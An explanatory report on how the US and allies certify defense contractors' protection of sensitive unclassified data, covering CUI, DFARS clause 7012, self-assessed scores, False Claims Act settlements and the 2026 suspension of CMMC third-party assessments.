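# Cyber Security Certification of Defense Contractors and Its Recognition Among Allies

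## What defense security certificates certify

Cyber security certification of defense contractors requires suppliers to show that they protect a defense ministry's data on their own computer networks. Most of this data is unclassified and includes drawings, specifications, test results and delivery schedules. As proof, a supplier either reports its own score or obtains a certificate from an assessor. The best-known program is the American Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and Germany have their own schemes. On July 13, 2026, the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside certification a general condition of contracts, so the program in force now differs from the one originally designed.

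### Clearing a company to hold secrets

Governments also run an older system, built around classified documents. It centers on the facility clearance, a government's finding that a company and its site may hold classified information. The US conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as the eCFR. Under its section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company must exist under US law, have its premises in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that its access would harm the national interest. The senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must each hold a personal clearance. The *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon office that handles clearances,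 explain that a personal clearance rests on an investigation of the employee, and that a cleared employee may still see only what the job requires.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. A government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it because a particular job requires access to classified material. To keep classified documents on its premises, the company also needs separate government approval of its safeguards.

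The safeguards are largely physical. Under the eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, contractors lock documents in government-approved containers, vaults or specially built rooms, check that everything is secure at the end of each working day, and post notices that anyone entering or leaving may be inspected. For Top Secret material, they number each item, keep receipts for every transfer, take an annual inventory and have two people destroy anything that is to be destroyed. Under the eCFR's *Storage*, they can guard a Top Secret container by having a cleared employee inspect it every two hours, among other options. Before a classified visit, the host company confirms the visitor's identity, clearance and need for the information.

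Government inspectors check whether the company does all this. Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, they may arrive unannounced and examine any area or receptacle that the company controls. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies to the government in writing that the company did so and corrected any problems it found. The clearance lasts until the government terminates or revokes it.

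### Sensitive data outside the safe

All of this applies only when there is classified information to protect. Under the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a contract that involves no access to classified information is not a classified contract, and the manual does not cover duties to protect other kinds of sensitive information.

A machine shop with thirty employees might mill a hinge bracket for a military aircraft. The aircraft maker sends it a drawing with the dimensions, alloy and tolerances. Because the drawing is unclassified, the shop doesn't need a security clearance, nobody can sponsor it for one, and no inspector comes. The shop keeps the file on the same office server as its payroll, and the machinists open it on a computer next to the milling machine. One bracket reveals little about the aircraft, but an intruder who breaks into the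 computers of enough such shops can collect a good part of the design.

The classified system covers computers only if the government has authorized them for classified work, and the shop's office network is not authorized. During a classified review, inspectors may also check how a contractor handles sensitive unclassified data, but only if the contractor already holds a clearance, has a classified contract that also covers such data, and has received the criteria beforehand. The shop meets none of these conditions.

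Methods designed for paper also work badly on files. A yearly inventory will turn up a missing numbered document, but it won't detect that an intruder copied the bracket drawing, because the original is still on the server. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, can be stolen the same way. A thief only has to get a copy out over the network, and anyone who has that copy can run the model. The developer's own files stay intact, and the developer has no way to take the copy back.

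Before 2010, US agencies each restricted sensitive unclassified information in their own way. A 2009 report counted more than 100 categories across the government, many without a clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. In November 2010 President Obama replaced them with a single label. According to his order, printed in the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), the old patchwork had led to inconsistent protection and needlessly impeded sharing. The order put the National Archives in charge of a public registry of approved categories and barred officials from using the new label when there was significant doubt about whether it applied.

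Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. The government, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created or possessed it. The NISPOM definition expressly excludes information that a private company holds in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or from work for one. If the machine shop develops a way of cutting titanium for its civilian customers, that method is not CUI, even if it is commercially valuable.

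Obama's order bound agencies and affected suppliers only once agencies wrote duties into contracts, which took years. A 2013 Pentagon rule, available on GovInfo, required safeguards only for technical information already marked to limit its distribution. NIST SP 800-171, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology standard that now governs CUI on company systems, came out in June 2015, according to *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* (Sekiteri, 2025).

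Other states faced the same gap but categorized information differently. Canada has "Protected" grades for sensitive information outside its national-security classifications. The lowest British and German grades, OFFICIAL and VS-NfD ("for official use only"), are formally part of the classification system, but they cover much of what a US official would mark as CUI, and a supplier can handle information at these grades without a facility clearance. CUI therefore has no exact foreign equivalent, which matters when one government considers accepting another's certificate.

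### What the certificate covers in the machine shop

The shop holds two kinds of protected information. The quantities and delivery dates in its order are federal contract information (FCI), meaning non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract. FCI is the lowest protected category and excludes simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment. The drawing belongs to the more sensitive category, CUI, if it falls under a registered category and the customer has marked it as CUI. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) clause on protecting defense data lists engineering drawings as an example of technical information.

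A security requirement is one rule in a standard. Contractors that handle federal contract information (FCI) must meet 15 basic requirements, and those that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet the 110 in NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2. One of the 110 is multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity with something in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone.

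An assessor judges a requirement by breaking it into assessment objectives, each a separate yes-or-no finding. Multi-factor authentication has four. The assessor checks whether the shop has identified its administrator accounts, whether administrators need a second proof of identity to log in at the machine itself, whether they need it to log in over the network, and whether ordinary users need it to log in over the network. The shop must meet all four, so it fails the requirement if the owner and the IT technician use phone codes but the machinists log in to the server with passwords alone. Sekiteri counts 320 objectives across the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, so a company that claims to meet the whole standard is claiming to meet all 320.

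The assessment scope is the set of systems, people and sites that the assessment covers. CMMC's scoping rules remained in the regulations after the July 2026 suspension. Under the eCFR's *Purpose*, the program applies to contractor systems that process, store or transmit FCI or CUI, and to those that provide security protection for them. The server that holds the drawing is therefore in scope, and so is the firewall that protects it, even though the firewall never stores the drawing. The payroll computer is out of scope only if a physical or logical barrier keeps it from handling the drawing.

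The shop can therefore either secure the whole office or move the drawings to two workstations and a small server on a separate network and have only those assessed. The second option is legitimate and cheaper, and may well be safer for the drawings, but the resulting status applies only to the small network, not to the company as a whole. The milling machine's controller may also be too old to meet some requirements. The eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* allows an "enduring exception" for equipment on which full compliance is not feasible. The shop records the exception in its security plan and does not have to plan to remove it.

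Flow-down means that the prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, passes security duties to its subcontractors. The aircraft maker passes the duties to the shop along with the drawing. If the shop then sends the drawing to a plating firm, it must pass on the duties too. A steel merchant who never receives the drawing has no CUI to protect. The classified system works similarly but has a firmer check, since the prime contractor must verify the subcontractor's clearance in a government database or with the responsible agency.

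### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the company judges its own compliance, enters the result in a Pentagon database (for CUI, as a numerical score) and has a senior manager affirm it. A buyer can conclude that someone in the company has gone through the requirements, or claims to have, and that a named person is accountable for the claim, but not that the claim is true. Sekiteri cites a 2019 audit by the Pentagon's Inspector General, whose auditors visited contractors already required to protect CUI and found that they did not apply the required controls consistently. The many faults included problems with multi-factor authentication and password rules. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had no set process for verifying contractors' networks, and that its contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI. The audit covered selected contractors, so it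 gives no failure rate for the industry, and it predates the requirement to report scores. It is still good evidence that companies did not reliably carry out the security clauses in contracts they had signed.

In a third-party assessment, an accredited outside firm makes the findings. CMMC calls this firm a C3PAO (CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization), and a single accreditation body, which the Pentagon must approve, decides which firms qualify. The assessors report to the company and to the Pentagon. The buyer learns that trained people who had no part in setting up the system examined the evidence and found it sufficient on a certain date. The company hires and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient, and the accreditation body exists partly to counter that.

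In a government assessment, the buyer's own staff assess the contractor. The Pentagon's team is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). In its most thorough check against NIST SP 800-171, the assessors review the company's self-assessment, read its documents, question its staff and have it demonstrate that its controls work as its security plan describes. The regulations assign the resulting score a "High" confidence level. A government team can visit only a limited number of companies.

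Under CMMC's rules, a self-assessed company receives a status in the database, while a company assessed by an outside firm or DIBCAC also receives a certificate. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) describes a rule under which contracting officers would not award or extend a contract without a current passing result of the kind the contract specified. Since July 2026, contracting officers may ask only for self-assessments and have instructions to remove third-party requirements from existing contracts and new solicitations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The Pentagon has kept the option of select government-led assessments. Suppliers still have the same duty to protect the data, but most no longer face the prospect of an outside assessment.

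A better assessor makes it more certain that the shop meets the 110 requirements. Whether meeting them would stop a particular thief depends on the thief and the standard, so the buyer learns no more about that from an accurate DIBCAC assessment than from an accurate self-assessment. A certificate also doesn't show that the drawing is still secret, because an intruder may have copied it before the assessment.

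### Recognition and mapping

Suppose a British aircraft company also sends the shop a drawing, and the British ministry wants its own proof of security. Recognition would mean that the ministry accepts the shop's American certificate in place of a British one. Many sources call this reciprocity.

Officials in the classified system have long relied on decisions made by other authorities without reexamining the evidence. Inside the US government, an agency does not repeat the clearance process for a company that already has a suitable final clearance from another agency. Between governments, under a Pentagon procedure for foreign visits (in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), the visitor's government gives security assurances about the visitor and, where appropriate, the visitor's firm. Such reliance requires trust in the other authority's inspectors and usually an agreement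 or rule that permits it.

A standards mapping is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another, and anyone can draw one up. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security controls, publishes one for the main Pentagon clause on protecting defense data. Each row pairs a passage of the clause with a control in the catalogue, describes how they relate and rates the strength of that relationship. The clause's requirement for "adequate security" is listed as a subset of one governance control, with a strength of 10, and as intersecting with another, with a strength of 8. Some passages have no counterpart in the catalogue.

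With a good mapping, the shop could show the British assessor the same log-in settings and records that it had collected for the American one, which would save real work. The British assessor would still have to carry out an assessment. Even when two standards match line by line, the certificates can differ in scope, date, the category of data they protect and who did the checking, and a table of requirements doesn't cover these differences. A supplier that assumes a mapping between standards means an ally's defense ministry will accept its certificate may discover the mistake only when it bids.

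## The US contract clauses and the self-assessed score

The machine shop's duty to protect the bracket drawing comes from its contract. Pentagon buyers follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), a set of purchasing rules that includes standard clauses they copy into contracts. The main clause on sensitive unclassified data is 252.204-7012, or 7012 for short. It has required contractors to meet the NIST standard since the end of 2017, before the Pentagon unveiled CMMC. The July 2026 suspension of third-party certification did not change the clause, which was still in force in December 2026.

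### The duties in clause 7012

The current text is the Department of Defense's *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). "Covered defense information" is essentially CUI in a defense contract, including what the Pentagon marks and provides for the job and what the contractor creates or collects while doing the work. The shop therefore has to protect the drawing it receives and may have to protect the machining program it writes from that drawing.

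The first duty is to provide "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. At a minimum, the contractor must implement the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 on every system that handles the data, and it must do more if it reasonably concludes that its circumstances call for it. The contractor may leave out a requirement if the Pentagon's chief information officer agrees in writing that the requirement doesn't apply or that another measure works equally well.

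As written, the clause ties each contract to whichever version of the standard is in effect when the buyer invites bids. New contracts would have switched automatically when NIST replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3. The Pentagon prevented this with a class deviation, an instruction that changes a clause across many contracts without the usual rulemaking. The notice, reproduced in *Class Deviation* by ND-ISAC, a defense industry group that shares information on cyber threats, requires contractors to comply with Revision 2.

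The contractor's second duty is to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. These include events that could harm a system or its data, so the shop can't wait until it is sure that the drawing was stolen. It must identify the computers, files and user accounts that the intruder compromised, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. To file the report, it needs a digital certificate of a type that the Pentagon has approved, and a shop that doesn't already have one will have to apply during the 72 hours. Because the period starts at discovery, a company that never notices an intruder doesn't have to report anything.

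The contractor must then keep copies of all affected systems and relevant monitoring records for at least 90 days after the report, while the Pentagon decides whether it wants them. The shop owner would probably want to wipe the server and get the milling machines running again, but that would destroy the best record of what the intruder took. The contractor must also send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center and, if asked, give investigators access to further information and equipment. The government must protect the company's trade secrets in this material, but it may share some of it with other organizations that the incident could affect and with counterintelligence investigators.

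Many small companies keep their files and email with a cloud provider. If those include protected data, the contractor must make sure that the provider's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. The contractor must also make sure that the provider follows the clause's rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence.

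Under the flow-down requirement, a contractor must copy the clause into every subcontract that involves protected data, even one for a commercial product, changing only the names of the parties. A subcontractor reports incidents directly to the Pentagon and gives the company that hired it the number of the incident report. That company learns that the subcontractor reported an incident, but the clause doesn't oblige the subcontractor to tell it which files the intruder copied.

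### Turning 110 requirements into one number

Signing a contract with clause 7012 committed a company to the standard, but buyers could not quickly see how much of it the company had implemented. According to the consultancy ITG, in February 2019 a senior Pentagon official told the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors, to develop a consistent method of assessing a whole company instead of checking each contract separately. The Department of Defense (2020) brought the method into its contracts with two further clauses, 252.204-7019 and 252.204-7020, through the same interim rule that introduced CMMC.

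Every company starts at 110, which represents full implementation, and loses 5, 3 or 1 points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The possible deductions add up to far more than 110, so a company that had a system security plan but met no other requirement would score −203. The plan describes which systems handle the data, how they connect to others and how the company meets each requirement. Without one, an assessor cannot calculate a score.

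Suppose that the shop has a plan and fails four requirements:

- It installs security updates only when someone remembers, which costs 5 points.
- The machinists log in with passwords alone. A company with no multi-factor authentication at all loses 5 points, but the owner and the IT technician use phone codes and nobody logs in from outside, so the shop loses 3.
- It sends drawings to the plating firm without encrypting them, which costs 3 points.
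- Its workstations don't lock themselves when the machinists walk away, which costs 1 point.

The deductions total 12, so the shop scores 98. Four failures could have produced a score anywhere from 90 to 106, depending on which requirements the shop failed. A written plan to fix a gap earns no points until the shop has fixed it.

The shop then entered its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the Pentagon's supplier database, with the date on which it expected to reach 110. Under the 2021 text of clause 7020 (Department of Defense, 2021), Pentagon staff could see every company's summary score, while a company's representatives could see only their own company's. A buyer could not tell from the 98 whether the shop was missing twelve minor safeguards or one important safeguard and a few smaller ones. The aircraft maker could not look up the score and had to ask the shop for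 it.

Under the Department of Defense's *252.204-7019 Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a bidder that had to implement the standard needed an assessment no more than three years old to compete for a contract. The provision set no general minimum score. A company that honestly reported a score of −59 met this condition, as did the shop with 98, although a buyer could prefer the shop. Under the Department of Defense's *252.204-7020 NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a company's own assessment carried a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". Only government assessors could raise the level to "Medium" or "High", and the company had to give them access to its premises, systems and staff.

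On February 1, 2026, another class deviation replaced these two clauses with clause 252.240-7997 and ended the self-assessment and score upload they required, as the security company Summit 7 (2026) explained to its customers. Contractors now meet their assessment duties through the CMMC clause, 252.204-7021, according to PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage. A company that assesses itself against the 110 requirements under CMMC still uses the same scale and database.

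The July 2026 suspension left these self-assessments in place, according to the National Law Review (2026). A contract can also contain clause 7012 without the CMMC clause, in which case the shop has to protect the drawing and report break-ins but has no score to post.

### When an invoice becomes a false claim

The main penalty for ignoring these duties comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the army. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Justice Department treats an invoice as false if the contractor knew it was not meeting the contract's security terms. This applies even if no data was stolen, because on this theory the government paid for protected work and did not get it.

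Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021. Ten of them involved clause 7012 and the NIST standard. Whistleblowers, typically employees with some responsibility for security or information technology, started 11 of the 17 cases. Few companies have been willing to fight such a case, so judges have rarely had to decide when an unmet security requirement makes an invoice false.

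Small subcontractors that sell to prime contractors can also face false-claims allegations. Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machines metal parts, paid to settle allegations that it had poorly protected drawings of parts it made for Pentagon primes, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. Although the company sold the parts to the primes, the government alleged that it had caused false claims to reach the Pentagon.

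### ILC Dover

The largest of these settlements came on November 3, 2026. ILC Dover, known for making NASA's space suits, and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies (together "ILC") asked for payment while knowing that they had not met their security duties. The law firm Crowell & Moring set out the alleged periods in Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026):

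| Duty | Alleged failure | Alleged period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a system security plan | No adequate, updated plan for the systems holding sensitive data | Jan. 1, 2018 – Mar. 10, 2022, and Sept. 1, 2022 – Oct. 30, 2024 |
| Implement the security requirements | Dozens unmet | Jan. 1, 2018 – Oct. 30, 2024 |
| Plan and carry out repairs | No adequate plans to correct the gaps | Jan. 1, 2018 – May 13, 2019, and Jan. 1, 2022 – Sept. 11, 2024 |
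| Post an assessment | Nothing posted by ILC Astrospace, and no valid assessment by ILC Dover | Nov. 30, 2020 – Oct. 30, 2024 |
| Use a suitable cloud provider | Sensitive data stored without checking the provider's security | Feb. 1, 2023 – Oct. 30, 2024 |

The settlement agreement does not explain how the government determined these dates, and Crowell & Moring caution against reading the gaps between them as periods of compliance. The unmet requirements came from two standards because the NASA contracts required NIST SP 800-53, a larger catalogue of controls.

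The allegation that ILC knew of its noncompliance relies heavily on its own consultants, who reported dozens of unmet requirements in November 2018 and again in September 2024. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government calculated that these findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21, out of a maximum of 110, if ILC had had the security plans needed to produce a score. The government also alleged that the companies won certain contracts for which they were ineligible because they lacked proper assessments.

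The cloud allegation involved engineering, manufacturing and quality documents. According to Arnold & Porter, the whistleblower's complaint went further than the settlement. He alleged that ILC Dover used the standard version of Microsoft's Office 365 for email instead of GCC High, the version built for sensitive government data. He also alleged that the company had "no organizational system" for identifying which of its contracts involved protected data, and that he could not persuade managers to deal with this until late 2023. If that is right, the company could not have known which of its systems the clauses covered, and any score it posted would have been based on guesswork.

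The whistleblower was Philip Root, the company's former director of cybersecurity. Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that he will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. Root said that he had raised his concerns internally and lost his job for it, and ILC appears to have settled that claim separately for $180,000. He had also sued a private equity firm that once owned ILC, the current owner Ingersoll Rand, and Gray Analytics, a security company that had worked for ILC and was an accredited CMMC assessor. The government joined the case only against ILC, and the claims against the others were voluntarily dismissed.

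ILC admitted no liability. Ingersoll Rand told Starks that it learned of the matter after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and that the company complied by October 2024. If that and the consultants' September score are both right, ILC made up 89 points within weeks. No court tested either side's account. Half of the $13 million counts as restitution, so ILC paid twice what the government put down as its loss. The government did not allege a security breach. Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that the published documents in a Raytheon settlement, where the allegations centered on the security of one internal network, also did not suggest that anyone had broken in.

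### Whether liability makes the scores reliable

Some lawyers argue that a company should prepare a self-assessment as carefully as it would prepare for an outside assessor. An article on Mondaq (2026) gives this advice for the suspension period, because an inaccurate score can still lead to a False Claims Act case. If companies followed this advice, the Pentagon would lose little by dropping outside assessments, but it would take evidence to know whether they do.

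The best test would be to have government assessors check the networks behind a random sample of posted scores. Without such a sample, the evidence is much weaker. The Inspector General's 2019 audit came too early to test posted scores. The settlements are more recent, and some show both what a company told the Pentagon and what outsiders found.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the clearest case. It posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its own consultants put the figure at −142, a difference of 246 points. The company did not correct the posted score until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. It posted 57 that month, 82 in October 2023 and 110 in May 2024, according to its settlement agreement with the Department of Justice (2025). The department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* records that MORSECORP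 paid that amount to settle and, unlike ILC, made admissions. Those admissions make the case better evidence than most of the others.

Pennsylvania State University, by contrast, disclosed in the database that it had not met some requirements. In the settlement agreement, the Department of Justice alleged that the university knowingly misstated when it expected to meet them all, and then did not pursue its plans for doing so. A contractor can therefore post an accurate score with a false completion date, which a government visit on the day of posting would not catch.

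These cases can't show how common inflated scores are, since companies with accurate scores rarely end up in a settlement. They do show how wrong a posted score can be, and that a company can leave it uncorrected after learning the truth, even under the threat of a lawsuit. ILC's alleged failures also continued for about three years after the Justice Department announced its initiative. The alleged failures at Johnson Controls lasted until August 2025, and the company agreed in November 2026 to pay $5 million over 25 contracts and subcontracts.

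Liability may still deter other companies. Successful deterrence produces no court cases, but there is some evidence of it. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and its private equity owner received credit for cooperating in a case that began with their own disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. Owners have a reason to look for problems in the companies they buy. Managers also have a reason to heed security warnings, because a security manager who is ignored can sue and has a large financial stake in the case.

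That last pressure depends on an insider who understands the requirements and is willing to sue, which is how most of the cases began. A thirty-person machine shop may have one part-time technician, who set up the server and would be reporting his own work. Seventeen settlements in five years is also very few for an industry in which tens of thousands of companies handle CUI. The payments were large, but a company that thinks it is very unlikely to be caught may still post an inflated score and fix the network later.

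The law can also discourage companies from checking their security. Crowell & Moring warn that an assessment that finds gaps may become evidence that the company knew about them. ILC's consultants produced such evidence in 2018, and a cynical manager could conclude that it is safer not to hire consultants. The Act limits this strategy, because "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. But it is easier to prove that a company ignored a written report than that it should have commissioned one.

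On this evidence, the False Claims Act makes lying about a score costly if the lie is discovered, and it gives a few well-placed people a reason to expose it. But the Act doesn't justify treating a self-score as equal to an outside assessment. The Pentagon's "Low" confidence label for self-scores still looks right. A buyer who needs to know whether the machinists use a second proof of identity has to send someone to watch them log in.

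## The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and its suspension

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was the Pentagon's plan for verifying that contractors met their cybersecurity requirements. It gave most contractors no new security duties but set out who would check their work. As of December 2026, only its self-assessments are in force.

### From five levels to three

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 directed the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for the defense industry's cyber security by February 1, 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Pentagon had already announced such a framework, CMMC, in 2019. It published the first version in January 2020 and wrote it into its purchasing rules that autumn.

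This first version had five levels. Companies that handled only FCI needed Level 1, and those that handled CUI needed Level 3. Level 3 consisted of the 110 NIST requirements and 20 more added by the Pentagon. Levels 4 and 5 added defenses against the most capable intruders. The program also graded "maturity", meaning how far a company had documented and managed its security practices. Nearly every contractor, including those that never handled CUI, would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, and a company would have had to meet every requirement to receive one.

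Contractors objected to the complexity, the number of requirements and above all the cost of outside assessments, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the industry. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, often called CMMC 2.0. It had three levels, dropped the 20 additional requirements and the maturity grades, and let companies with the least sensitive data assess themselves. It also let companies fix some gaps after the assessment.

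The Pentagon took almost four years to make this version binding. A rule of October 2024 established the program, including its levels, scoring and accreditation of assessors. A second rule, of September 2025, put CMMC into contracts from November 10, 2025. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the four phases in which the Pentagon planned to introduce it. In the first phase, contractors could meet the requirement by assessing themselves. From November 2026, many companies with CUI would have needed an outside assessment. The Pentagon would have added Level 3 reviews from November 2027 and applied CMMC to all covered contracts from November 2028. It stopped the program in the first phase.

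### What each level requires

The table gives the design of 2024, and its last column gives the rules in force in December 2026.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | How often | Repairs within 180 days | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, for FCI | 15 | The company | Every year | No | In force |
| Level 2 (self), for CUI outside the defense categories | 110 | The company | Every three years | Yes, for minor gaps | In force, and now used for defense CUI too |
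| Level 2 (C3PAO), for defense-related CUI | The same 110 | An accredited outside firm | Every three years | Yes, for minor gaps | Suspended |
| Level 3, for CUI tied to critical programs | The 110 and 24 more | DIBCAC, after an outside firm has certified Level 2 | Every three years | Yes, if the company meets at least 20 of the 24 | Suspended |

At every level, a senior manager must also affirm each year that the company still complies. According to the Department of War, a Level 2 self-assessment lapses without this affirmation.

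As originally designed, Level 2 required an outside firm to assess any company whose CUI fell into the defense group of the National Archives registry, a group that includes controlled technical information. Other Level 2 companies could assess themselves. The bracket drawing falls into the defense group, so the machine shop would have needed an outside assessor from November 2026, but under the rules now in force it assesses itself.

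The 24 additional requirements at Level 3 come from the 35 in NIST SP 800-172, a supplement to the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. NIST wrote the supplement to defend against advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced intruders, often working for a state, who try to stay inside a network for a long time. The 110 requirements were not designed for attackers that capable.

The Pentagon program office that buys the goods decides which level a contract needs, but its officials had little preparation for the choice. GAO reports that 267 people in the acquisition workforce had completed the introductory CMMC course by September 2025, two months before the first phase began. The program's managers wanted about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the intended audience, to take the course within a year.

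Under the program's regulation (32 CFR Part 170), a company can pass Level 2 with unmet requirements only if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and each unmet requirement is worth one point. The regulation makes an exception to the one-point limit for encryption that works but lacks government validation. The company must still meet a few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, from the start. A qualifying company receives a conditional status, which lets it win contracts but lapses if the company doesn't close the gaps within 180 days. Level 2 status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, even if the company closes the gaps later.

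The machine shop, which scored 98 in its self-assessment, would not qualify. Only one of its four gaps, the workstations that don't lock themselves, is worth a single point and could wait. The shop must fix the other three first. A competitor with 22 minor gaps would score only 88 and could still receive conditional status, but a buyer who knows only the two scores would rank the machine shop higher.

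### An outside assessment of the machine shop

Companies that have fixed their security gaps can still voluntarily obtain a Level 2 certificate from an outside firm, although Pentagon buyers may not require one for now.

The shop first limits the scope to its separate network, which has two workstations and a small server, and describes that network in its system security plan. If an outside company manages the server, its services are also in scope. The milling machine's controller counts as specialized equipment. The assessor reads how the shop manages the controller's risks but does not test the controller against the other requirements.

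The shop then hires an assessment firm, which it can find in an online marketplace run by The Cyber AB. The Cyber AB is the program's accreditation body and works for the Pentagon under a no-cost contract. Before an assessment firm can be accredited, it must pass DIBCAC's Level 2 assessment of its own network. An assessor who recently helped the shop prepare may not take part. The team needs a second certified assessor and a lead assessor with at least five years of experience in cyber security, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

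The assessors begin with the security plan because it describes how the shop believes it meets each requirement. Then they work through the 320 assessment objectives, an average of just under three per requirement. The first requirement in the standard is that a company limit access to its systems to authorized users, programs acting for them, and authorized devices. For three of its six objectives, the assessors check whether the shop has identified the authorized users, programs and devices. For the other three, they check whether the system keeps out all others.

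To judge these objectives, the assessors can examine documents, interview staff and test the system. They might compare the list of user accounts with the payroll and find an account for a machinist who left in March, or ask the technician how he learns that someone has left. They might also have him plug an unregistered laptop into the network to see whether it reaches the server. If the laptop connects, a written policy would satisfy none of the last three objectives. Documents must be final, so the shop can't present a policy that it drafted the night before and hasn't adopted.

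Assessors must reach a finding on all 320 objectives, but they do not have to test every one. According to CSIS, they examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected measures. Every certificate therefore rests partly on the company's own documents and what its staff told the assessors. Assessors can look at nearly everything in an office with two workstations, but they have to sample in a company with 4,000.

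If the assessors find an objective unmet, the shop has ten business days after they finish to submit more evidence, unless the assessment firm has already delivered its report. If the shop meets all 110 requirements, the firm enters the result in a Pentagon database and issues the certificate. The shop can dispute a finding with the firm and then with The Cyber AB. The shop must keep the evidence for six years.

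After certification, no outside assessor has to return for three years. The contractor's owner affirms each year that the company still complies, which is effectively a self-assessment. A contractor that stops installing updates in the second month keeps its certificate until someone discovers the lapse.

### What a certificate costs

According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay approximately $102,000 for its first outside assessment at Level 2, including the annual statement. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessors, and the rest covers the company's own time and the cost of preparing evidence. GAO reports that the Pentagon's estimates across all types of assessment range from $4,042 to $117,768.

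The U.S. Small Business Administration estimated the cost at $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon cited both figures when it announced the suspension.

Most of the difference comes from what the two agencies count. The Pentagon assumed that companies already met the 110 requirements, as their contracts had obliged them to since 2017, so it left out new equipment, security staff and the work of bringing a deficient network up to standard. CSIS treats the SBA's number as a total that can include such work.

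The SBA's figures give little support for suspending outside assessments in particular. By its estimate, a company that may assess itself still pays $388,600, about two-thirds of what a company needing an outside assessment pays. The suspension therefore saves at most the remaining $205,200, and probably less, because the companies behind the two estimates may differ. If the SBA is right, most of the expense comes from meeting the standard, which the Pentagon has not relaxed.

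The main disagreement is over whether the cost of meeting the standard should count against CMMC. Supporters argue that a company that needs $400,000 to comply has been taking the government's money for work it promised and did not do, while honest competitors paid for their security and had to include it in their prices. That is a good argument about companies that have handled CUI for years, but a weaker one about companies seeking their first defense contract. A newcomer would have had to pay for the network and the assessment before it could compete, with no earlier contract over which to spread the expense. The Pentagon also declined, when it wrote the rules, to promise to reimburse the cost of reassessment. Companies with fixed-price contracts can recover that money only by bidding higher.

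Many small firms may also have faced unnecessary demands for Level 2. The Pentagon expected most of them to need only Level 1, but according to CSIS, prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not require CUI, because the primes were unsure whether they would have to share some later. A prime carries the legal risk if it sends CUI to an unprotected supplier, while the supplier pays for the protection, so demanding Level 2 costs the prime little.

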